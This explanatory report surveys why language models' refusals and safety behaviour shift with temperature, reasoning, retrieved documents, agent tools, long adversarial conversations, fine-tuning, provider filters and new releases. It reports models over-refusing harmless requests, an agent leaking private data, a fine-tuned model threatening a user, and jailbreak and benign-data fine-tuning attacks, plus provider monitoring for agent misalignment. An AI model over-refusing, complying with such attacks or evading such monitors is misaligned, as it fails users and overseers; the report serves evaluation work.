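A model writes one word fragment at a time, choosing each according to its probability. The temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely fragments, and an early choice can determine whether the reply becomes a refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, for some prompts, opening sentences with similar meanings led to opposite outcomes.

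Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens. He sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that start the random choices). A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests. Many of these changes were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests whose label changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

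Higher temperatures made all four models less consistent. Across the five seeds, the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Temperature 0 should always produce the most likely text, but one model gave five identical replies to only 17.6% of requests, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware. Some label changes came from the judge model, which sometimes labelled identical replies differently.

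For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the most common label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends at least three runs per request for most tests. Three runs show what a model usually does, but a majority vote hides rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, a single run will miss it 90% of the time and three runs will miss it 73% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Users can find such failures by asking again. Where a model had complied at least once, the median number of attempts needed was about two.

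These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Larsen also used only harmful requests, so the results don't show how much over-refusal varies.

### Reasoning effort

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers can often turn this on or choose how much reasoning the model does. Evidence conflicts on whether more reasoning leads to better safety decisions.

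*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compared four open models with reasoning on and off, using 2,500 harmful and 2,885 benign requests and 32 responses to each request in each mode. Whether a model usually complied or refused stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests. Where it changed, the Qwen, Olmo and Phi models tended to comply more with both harmful and benign requests when reasoning was on, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. No model improved on both kinds of request.

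The reasoning often came too late to affect whether the model refused. Ri and colleagues could predict refusal or compliance with up to 88% accuracy from a model's internal state at the first word of its reasoning.

Other tests of the Qwen3 family mostly found more harm with reasoning turned on. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found that, on 2,000 harmful requests, reasoning raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% in the 14B and from 30.9% to 41.5% in the 32B. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) also found an increase in harm in four Qwen3 models. But in *SafeRBench* (2025), reasoning made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier and the mid-sized ones safer.

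In one test, GPT-OSS-120B gave more safe responses at higher reasoning effort. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful aims into fragments that the model had to piece together. The share of safe responses rose from 72% at low effort to 91% at medium and 92% at high.

Training is one likely reason the results conflict. Some developers teach models to check requests against a safety policy as they reason, and both GPT-OSS results point towards caution. The tests also differ. Reasoning can help a model notice a hidden aim, but when the harm is easier to see, reasoning may mostly give the model more chances to justify an answer. *SafeRBench* also scored how risky and usable the responses were, which may explain why its mid-sized models did better than in the other Qwen tests.

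### Tools and retrieved documents

Many applications search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses 0.3% of the time without documents and 7.9% with documents that a classifier had rated safe. One cause was that the model used harmless information in harmful ways. Some of the documents may also have been unsafe, because the classifier was designed mainly to judge responses.

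*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) tested five models on four benchmarks. Refusals fell on all four once the models could look up outside information, and safety instructions only partly restored them. These benchmarks don't measure how models handle harmless requests, which retrieval can also affect. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes models refusing harmless questions because some of the retrieved text was harmful. A hospital chatbot that searches a toxicology manual could therefore answer harmful questions or refuse harmless ones.

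Tools that act on the world add another risk. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models complied more readily when they worked through a browser or a series of tools. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran an agent built on Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated office tasks. They recorded safety violations in 3% of debugging runs and 4% of system-administration runs, but in 80% of data-handling runs and all 100 research and communication runs.

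The last figure probably overstates the harm, because the labels depended mainly on which tools the agent used and how sensitive the files were, and couldn't show whether an email contained private data. But an agent that reads private files and then sends a message could still leak private data, and checking one step at a time is a poor defence. A judge model given only single steps caught 53% of the runs with violations and wrongly flagged 38% of the safe ones. An agent that can read patient records should need a person's approval before it sends anything outside the hospital.

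### Conversation length

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models, each in conversation with a second copy of itself playing a persistent user with a harmful aim. A classifier judged 85% to 100% of first replies safe, but only 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies. The share of safe replies fell for all three models, although the test covered only two harmful requests, one about medical advice and one about weapons.

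The decline continued even as the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further ones more likely. The classifier may also have missed harmful aims in mildly worded messages.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues placed their test questions after up to about 100 rounds of ordinary conversation. As the conversation grew, the models with personas refused more unsafe questions, and their behaviour drifted back towards that of the same models without a persona. In conversations about the character itself, they also refused more safe questions. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the decline that Salmani and Lewis found, and pressure from the user probably explains much of it.

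Long inputs can disrupt safety behaviour even without any pressure. In the GPT-OSS-120B test, the safe share at low reasoning effort fell from 72% with no added text to an average of 27% across all lengths. At high effort, it fell only from 92% to 80%. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that agents' refusal rates changed unpredictably as the input grew, and differently in each model, though the hosting companies' filters may have caused some refusals.

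OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends limiting how much text users can enter and how much the model can write. A hospital could also start a new conversation after a set number of messages. It should check that the output limit doesn't cut off the warnings at the end of medical answers.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a customer's own examples. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training, according to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar result for two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Standard fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of both, though less than training on harmful material did. The paper's proposed method preserved safety much better, but customers can use it only where they control the training.

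The effect of fine-tuning on safety can vary in size even when the customer repeats the same procedure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five similarly fine-tuned copies of each model and found that their harmfulness scores differed. A safety test of one copy is therefore weak evidence about the safety of another.

Fine-tuning can also cause harm that a count of refusals doesn't measure. GPT-4o-mini still refused many harmful requests after fine-tuning, but the answers it did give could be more toxic. One fine-tuned version threatened to kill the user for voting, which the original model had not done.

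Providers can screen training data for harmful content, but *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) found that training on data that looks harmless can still increase a model's compliance with harmful requests. The study didn't cover manual data review or tests of the finished model, which some providers may also use. A customer should run its own safety tests on the finished model, even if the provider has accepted the data.

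### Comparing two configurations

Adding documents to a Cohere model also changes its safety mode, so a before-and-after test would mix the effects of the two changes. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares responses with no documents, random documents, documents on the topic, and documents that contain the exact answer, and a customer could copy this design. If random documents change the refusal rate as much as relevant ones, the content of the documents is probably not the cause.

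| Setting | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The exact text, including any persona, and any safety mode that adds instructions |
| Sampling | Temperature, number of runs per request, and the judge model with its instructions |
| Reasoning | Whether it is on, the effort level, and the limit on output length |
| Tools and documents | The list of tools and their permissions, and saved copies of the retrieved passages in the same order |
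| Conversation | The earlier messages, and the point at which the test request appears |
| Fine-tuning | The identifier of the fine-tuned copy, with the original model tested alongside it |
| Platform | The cloud service that runs the model, and its filters |

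## Why two releases of one model family behave differently

A hospital that moves its chatbot to a new release of the same model may also get a new filter, new defaults and new provider safeguards. Nurses notice only that the chatbot answers more or fewer questions than before. Some of these parts can also change while the model keeps its name, so a hospital may see the same effect without upgrading anything.

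| Cause | New model name? | What an outsider can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Yes | Different wording or more partial answers, with no block in the response data |
| A new adjustable filter | Yes, at Google | Different ratings for nearly identical text |
| A changed default | Usually | A difference that disappears when the application sets the value itself |
| A changed provider safeguard | Not always | A jump or drop in blocks on one subject |
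| A repointed alias | No | A different model version in the response data, if the provider reports it |
| Changed hardware or serving software | No | Small shifts on harmless requests too |

Several of these often change on the same day, so one sign alone rarely settles the matter.

### Retraining

Before GPT-5, OpenAI mainly trained its models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this could fail in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. When they asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for the technical details of setting off a firework charge from a distance, it supplied them, but it refused when they reworded the request to sound more suspicious. Both requests sought the same information, so o3 was reacting to the user's apparent intent rather than to how dangerous the answer would be.

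For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a method it calls safe-completions, which trains the model to give as much help as it safely can. The first stage uses worked examples. An existing model reads a request together with the relevant safety policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model removes unsafe answers, and OpenAI trains the new model on the rest without showing it the policy, so that it learns to apply the rules from memory. The examples teach three kinds of response:

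- a direct answer, when the request is harmless
- general guidance without working details, when the subject is restricted but not forbidden
- a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives, when even a partial answer would be unsafe

In the second stage, the model practises on further requests and receives a reward for each answer:

r = h × s

Here h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation scores 0 for safety, and a minor one scores somewhere in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of why the model can't answer or a safer way to reach the same goal. With invented scores, the firework question might work out like this:

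| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "Sorry, I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General safety advice and where to find the manufacturer's figures | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Because OpenAI multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. A bare refusal is safe but gets a low reward, so training favours useful answers that stay within the policy.

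OpenAI also rewrote the policy. Under the old rules on illicit behaviour, the model refused any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. The new test is whether the answer would provide "meaningful facilitation", that is, materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A question about the most effective strategies of car thieves now gets a broad overview of well-known methods. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should still refuse, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

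The model refuses less often because it now gives partial answers to requests it used to refuse. This need not increase harm, because those answers leave out the details that would help someone cause it. A member of the public who asks about a lethal dose might now be given the warning signs of an overdose and the number of the poisons line, but still not the dose itself.

To test the method in a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in the safety method. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, though these models differ in many other respects. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and judge models graded four answers to each prompt.

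In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion version was safer than the other version on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The two were about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts, except that the safe-completion version was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit acts. From o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, the share of safe answers rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

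People also compared answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Comparison | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, judge models rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

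All these results come from OpenAI. The judge models' helpfulness scale also favours the new method, because it gives a bare refusal the lowest score and rewards safety advice that a user may not want. The human ratings are better evidence of helpfulness, since reviewers chose between two answers. Neither test shows whether someone could combine several partial answers into something dangerous, because the graders scored each answer separately.

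The change also makes refusal counts harder to compare across releases. GPT-5's reply to the firework question begins with "Sorry" and then offers safety standards, a checklist for suppliers and other help. A program that searches for apologies would count this reply as a refusal, while a judge model might count it as partial help. The refusal count on that prompt could even rise from o3 to GPT-5, since o3 complied in full. A team has to grade the content of the answers to know whether a new release is safer.

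Others besides OpenAI are also moving away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method is more cautious, changing only how the model words a refusal and not which requests it refuses.

### Filters that change with the model

Google ties the adjustable filters on Google Cloud to the model and doesn't give them separate version numbers. When a hospital upgrades, it can't keep the old filter with the new model or try the new filter with the old model, so it can't directly measure the separate effects of the model and the filter.

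In a Google Cloud forum post, *Safety Settings not being applied correctly*, ChrisMICDUP described sending a message with obscenities and a death threat to two releases of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both tests used the same code, with every filter set to block only high-probability content. With release 001, Google blocked the response and rated it high for harassment and dangerous content. With release 002, every rating was low or negligible. A reply said the filter had probably changed with the model.

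That is plausible, but the developer's test code prints the ratings for the model's reply, not for the user's message. The new model may have written a milder reply, in which case retraining would explain the lower ratings. Later results on 002 were also inconsistent. One offensive remark about swimming pools sometimes passed, but was blocked once with a high harassment rating.

Comparing the replies would help separate the two explanations. If both models wrote nearly the same thing and only the ratings differed, the filter probably changed. Google doesn't return blocked text, though, so the developer would need a setting that reports ratings without blocking.

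The effect of a setting can change too. In the forum thread *Flash 2-0 doesn't respect BLOCK_NONE on ALL harm categories*, a developer reported that `BLOCK_NONE` no longer stopped the filters from blocking on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The developer had to use `OFF`, but `OFF` caused an error on other models at the time. An application that used several Gemini models therefore needed a different setting for some of them to get the same result.

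### Changed defaults

If an application leaves a setting out, the provider chooses the value, and the choice may differ between models. Google's default for the Gemini API has gone from blocking a good deal to blocking nothing:

| Date | Models | Default for the adjustable filters |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Gemini API models at the time | Block medium and high probability in all four categories |
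| September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro-002 and 1.5 Flash-002 | Not applied |
| Late 2026 | Gemini 2.5 and later | Off |

In 2024, Google described the default filters as a baseline suitable for most applications. It now leaves them off by default, citing the model's own safety. The main protection has moved from filters, which customers can adjust and whose blocks software can count, to the model's training, which customers can't adjust.

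Two changes in the September 2024 release could both lead to fewer blocked or refused requests. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024), in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*, announced that Google would no longer apply the filters by default, so that developers could choose their own configuration. They also said that the new models refused less often. Both changes would have affected a hospital that had never set a threshold and moved to 1.5 Pro-002, even if it changed only the model name in its code.

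A team can test whether a changed default caused the difference by setting every threshold explicitly and running the same requests on both models. If a difference remains, the new model or a new filter is the more likely cause.

Defaults unrelated to filters can also affect safety. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-5 used medium reasoning effort by default, GPT-5.1 used none, and GPT-5.5 went back to medium. More reasoning makes some models more cautious and others more compliant, so an application that never set the level could have become stricter or looser with either upgrade. GPT-6 Astra has no setting for zero reasoning and doesn't accept a custom temperature, so a team that ran its earlier safety tests at temperature 0 can't repeat them in the same way.

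### Safeguards matched to capability

A more capable model can give more help to someone planning harm, so a provider may use stricter classifiers with it than with its predecessor. Anthropic says it matches its safeguards to each model's capabilities.

Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It estimates that building a narrower classifier first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

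A hospital that upgraded from Opus to Fable would therefore have seen far more blocks on biology, even if Fable itself was no more likely to refuse than Opus. Anthropic returns a category with each block, so the hospital could tell that a classifier was responsible. Anyone who tested the models and counted every missing answer as a refusal would wrongly attribute the blocks to the model's training.

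OpenAI added a different kind of safeguard with GPT-6 Astra. When the model works as an agent, OpenAI runs checks in the background for signs of misalignment, which means the model may be pursuing something its users or developers didn't intend. These checks can stop a conversation for review. An agent that always finished a task on an earlier model might therefore stop partway through the same task on this one, even if the user's request was harmless.

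Newer releases can be less strict. In September 2026, Anthropic released new models and changed its safeguards at the same time. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Because the safeguards had also changed, a security team that upgraded that week and saw fewer blocks could not assume the new model was the cause.

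Customers had been asking for looser safeguards. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

### Changes under the same name

Two months after the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier without changing the model's name. It first rewrote the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, with advice from internal and external experts. It then produced new training examples from those rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research. Biology-related fallbacks fell by 85% as a result.

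The update took effect on 6 August 2026 in Anthropic's own apps and API platform. Anthropic listed Amazon Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as "to follow" but gave no dates. For a time, two hospitals could send the same question to the same model and get different results because they had bought access from different companies. A hospital that compared test results from July and September would also have seen a large change in biology blocks, even though the model had not changed.

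**Aliases.** OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` points to a recent model from ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced it on 5 May 2026 and moved it to newer versions on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. An application that used the alias throughout would have run on five versions in about five months. OpenAI recommends its numbered models for production and suggests `chat-latest` for trying out recent improvements.

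A provider can point an alias to a newer model even if the alias contains a version number. OpenAI released `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` on 3 March 2026 and pointed it to a newer model 13 days later. Some aliases don't contain the word "latest". In January 2026, OpenAI moved `gpt-realtime-mini`, a voice model, from its October snapshot to its December one. Customers who wanted the older version could still call it by its dated name.

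OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint, and warns that customers whose rules rely on its scores may need to recalibrate them. Suppose a hospital blocks any answer that scores above 0.6 for self-harm instructions. If a classifier upgrade lowers an answer's score from 0.65 to 0.55, the answer will get through, even though neither the hospital's rule nor the model that wrote the answer has changed.

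Providers also change the software and hardware that run a model. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and said that the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, were unchanged. In September, it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If the hospital's chatbot reads photographs of medicine labels, a fix like this could change which drug it recognises, and so whether it treats a question as dangerous.

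### What pinning a snapshot fixes

Pinning means calling a model by the name of one snapshot instead of an alias. It protects the hospital from repointed aliases, but much of the system around the model can still change:

| Part of the system | Does pinning the model fix it? |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Yes, if the provider honours the name, until it retires the snapshot |
| Adjustable filters on Google Cloud | Yes, because Google doesn't update the filter of a released model |
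| OpenAI's moderation classifier | No, it has its own snapshot and alias |
| Classifiers and enforcement rules that the provider runs | No |
| The fallback model | Only if the hospital names it |
| Serving software and hardware | No |

Even the first row depends on the provider. In May 2025, developers discovered that Google had redirected the dated model name `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` to a version from 6 May. In the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one of them posted the response to a call to the March version, and its `model_version` field listed the May version.

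Several developers reported worse reasoning, and requests that had taken 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. One wrote that the new version was turning away rape victims, which would be a serious change in safety behaviour, but the post included no examples.

Participants in the thread disagreed about whether Google had broken a promise. Most argued that a date in a model's name implies that the model won't change, and that an outage would have been easier to diagnose than a silent substitution. Others pointed out that Google had labelled the model a preview and reserved the right to change previews without notice. The label allowed Google to withdraw the model, but the name would still have misled developers about which version was answering.

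Participants in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* compared outputs at temperature 0 with a fixed seed and found that the redirect didn't apply on Google's cloud service, which still ran the March version. The same name therefore led to different models on Google's two platforms.

The same thing later happened to the May version. In another thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer noticed that its answers now resembled those of the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reply confirmed that the dated name now led to that model. Both cases involved previews, so they are weak evidence about how Google treats its stable releases, but they are a good reason not to build a patient-facing service on a preview.

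### When a pinned model seems to have changed

Customers often suspect that a provider has secretly altered a model, and they usually have no way to check. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes using log probabilities, numbers that some providers return to show the model's estimated probability for each possible next word fragment. They sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each one model at one provider.

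The numbers vary slightly even when the model has not changed, partly because providers process many customers' requests together and spread them over different machines. The researchers therefore compared averages from one day to the next and flagged only shifts far outside an endpoint's usual range. In laboratory tests, a similar comparison could detect a single extra step of training.

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of observation | Suspected changes |
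|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Microsoft Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| All ten providers | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 years of combined observation, which is evidence against the idea that OpenAI often alters models in secret. But that record is short enough that the true rate could still be as high as about one change per endpoint every two years. The ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google.

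The method also can't identify what changed, because new weights, different chips and updated software can all shift the numbers. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method would also miss a new classifier that acts only on risky subjects, because the prompt "x" wouldn't trigger it. The absence of detected changes at OpenAI is therefore evidence about its models but little evidence about its safeguards.

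In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues describe a later method that works without log probabilities. They searched for short inputs for which a model's two most likely first words have almost the same probability. Even a tiny change to the model can widen the gap enough that one of the words stops appearing. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. For one of these, the hosting company Together AI had announced in its changelog that it was redirecting requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model. The endpoints were cheap on average, so leading commercial models may change less often.

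Faults can produce the same symptoms as a deliberate change. The same paper cites Anthropic's account of infrastructure bugs in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A customer who noticed the worse answers could have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had replaced the model.

The difference may also be due to chance. Larsen found that an unchanged model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If a nurse gets an answer on Monday and a refusal on Friday, that alone is very weak evidence that the model has changed. The hospital may also have altered something, such as the documents that the chatbot searches.

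The likelihood of a secret swap depends on who runs the model. If a dated OpenAI snapshot starts behaving differently, chance, a new safeguard or a change in the hospital's own software is a better first guess than new weights. A substitution is much more plausible with a preview, or with an open-weight model on a third-party host. The response data can settle some cases, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only if the provider reports the true version. A change in the weights and a hardware fault can look identical from outside, in which case only the provider can tell which occurred.

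## What repeated tests of model families have found

Users have complained for years that particular versions of language models had become worse, but few people have checked by asking successive versions the same questions.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The test included 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. The share that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% in March to 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's share rose from 2% to 8%.

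Other results in the paper drew more attention and more criticism. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers seemed to fall from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so the model might only have switched its default answer from "prime" to "not prime". When Chen and colleagues added composite numbers, accuracy fell less, from 84% to 51%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing also dropped sharply, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code.

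The safety result has a similar weakness, because the test didn't include harmless questions that resembled the sensitive ones. GPT-4 might simply have become more likely to refuse any question. Later studies are much larger, but several have the same problem.

### The same attacks on two generations

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested four models and then their successors with the same 726 prompts. Twenty-six red teamers, people who try to make a system misbehave, wrote the prompts in 363 pairs, each with one text-only prompt and one that included an image. The prompts covered illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour.

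People then rated every response from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"), giving 82,256 ratings. Ford and colleagues also report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful response. It rose by 8 percentage points for GPT and 10 for Claude, and fell by 7 for Mistral's Pixtral models and 5 for Alibaba's Qwen models. The last two columns below come from the ratings in the appendix.

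| Model | Attack success | Ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse | Outright refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 15.2% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 12.7% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9% | 5.7% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 8.2% | 1.4% |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 53.4% | 2.1% |
| Pixtral Large | 55% | 43.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 30.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen Omni | 34% | 26.9% | 40.0% |

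The attack success rates closely match the share of responses rated above "not at all harmful", so they seem to include "mildly harmful" responses, which the rating guide describes as having a minor, negligible impact. These mild ratings account for the whole increase between GPT-4o and GPT-5. They rose from 4.0% to 13.9%, while ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse fell slightly. For Claude, both the attack success rate and the share of responses rated "moderately harmful" or worse rose.

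A drop in refusals explains much of the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Ford and colleagues count a refusal as "not at all harmful", and outright refusals accounted for almost two-thirds of GPT-4o's ratings but almost none of GPT-5's. This fits OpenAI's switch to training that favours partial answers. The effect is clearest for prompts with images, most of which GPT-4o refused. Attack success on these rose from 9% with GPT-4o to 27% with GPT-5. On text prompts, which GPT-4o had refused less often, it fell from 30% to 26%.

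The main text of the paper gives a different figure for GPT-4o on text, 0.043, which is almost certainly a mistake. It would make GPT-5's 0.262 a sixfold rise and a large regression, but the same paper describes a fall of 4%, which is a small improvement. The appendix figures of 0.30 and 0.26 fit that fall and the average across models that the paper reports for text prompts.

In Ford and colleagues' appendix, more than three-quarters of the ratings for both Claude models were for harmless replies that engaged with the prompt, and Claude refused outright far less often than GPT-4o. This is evidence against their explanation that Claude's harm ratings were low because it refused frequently.

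The raters are another possible source of error. Seventeen people rated the first generation and 12 rated the second, apparently with no overlap, since one analysis lists 29 participants. If the second group was more willing to call a response mildly harmful, GPT and Claude could seem to get worse without changing. A stricter group wouldn't explain why Pixtral and Qwen improved. But raters who disagreed about GPT-5 and Claude mostly chose neighbouring ratings, such as "not at all" and "mildly" harmful, and mild ratings make up most of the increase in harmful ratings. Having the second group also rate a sample of the old responses could have shown whether it was stricter.

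The study also used only one response per prompt from each model, so some differences on individual prompts are due to chance. Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni differ from their predecessors in more than age. The prompts were all attacks, so the results don't measure how often the models refuse ordinary users.

### Do families keep their character?

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (May 2026), a larger audit, Al Hasan and Biswas appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They ran 21 open-weight models on four sets of prompts and collected over 7 million responses. They measured how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to toxic ones. They concluded that both tendencies are stable within model families across generations, so one version gives a reasonable picture of its family.

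Their evidence supports a weaker claim. Here are the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from two families (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training). OR-Bench is a set of requests that sound risky but are mostly harmless. ToxiGen is a hate-speech dataset that also includes harmless statements.

| Model | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmless ToxiGen prompts refused | Toxic OR-Bench prompts answered unsafely |
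|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 10.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 | 11.1% | 17.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.7% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 | 0.9% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| Qwen 2 | 2.9% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 0.2% |

Llama refused more than Qwen in every generation, but its over-refusal fell by two-thirds on OR-Bench and by half on ToxiGen between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Al Hasan and Biswas tested whether the differences between families were larger than the differences between generations within a family. Neither result was statistically significant, partly because each family had so few generations.

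Across the 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts was unrelated to how often it answered toxic ones unsafely, so a buyer cannot assume that a model that refuses a lot is safe. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and still answered 11.7% of its toxic ones unsafely.

The audit ran the models directly, without a provider's filters or safeguards. Customers can't run GPT, Claude or Gemini that way, so the results provide little evidence about them.

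### Newer models and plainly harmful orders

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 models, including commercial ones, in a setting close to the hospital's. They gave the models control of a simulated robot in a patient's room, with 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give a patient medicine labelled for someone else. They used a judge model to assess whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

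On average, the models violated those principles in 54.4% of cases. Newer models tended to violate them less often, with a correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate. Claude and GPT improved consistently, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes got worse from one release to the next.

Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote every instruction as a harmless one. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of these and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, more than other Claude models. By contrast, later Gemini releases refused far fewer harmless instructions than Gemini 2.5 Flash (46.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (34.4%).

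Across all 72 models, violations and over-refusal were unrelated, as Al Hasan and Biswas had found. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, the models with the fewest violations refused harmless instructions most often. Each family had only seven models, but customers compare models within a family when they upgrade, and an improvement on harmful requests may come with more refusals of legitimate ones.

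Al Hasan and Biswas describe Llama as a conservative family that rarely produces unsafe text, but in the robot test, all 17 Llama models broke the ethical principles in more than 60% of cases. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that models refuse less reliably when they have to reply with structured commands instead of ordinary sentences. The harms also differ, since a model that has learned not to insult a minority may still not refuse to adjust a life-support machine. A family's good safety record in chat is therefore weak evidence that an agent built on it will be safe.

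The robot study has its own weaknesses. OpenAI models wrote the instructions and judged the responses, and the researchers checked only 45 judgements by hand. The harmful orders were also undisguised. That may be why newer GPT models looked safer here than in the study by Ford and colleagues, who used prompts designed to deceive.

Akinode, Li and colleagues (*TukaBench*, 2026) also found that newer GPT models were safer. They tested the models with harmful prompts in English and seven African languages, and counted an attack as successful only if the response substantively fulfilled the harmful aim.

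| Model | Attack success in English | Attack success in African languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Grok 3 | 32.8% | 31.5% |
| Grok 4 | 23.1% | 9.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9% | 11.6% |

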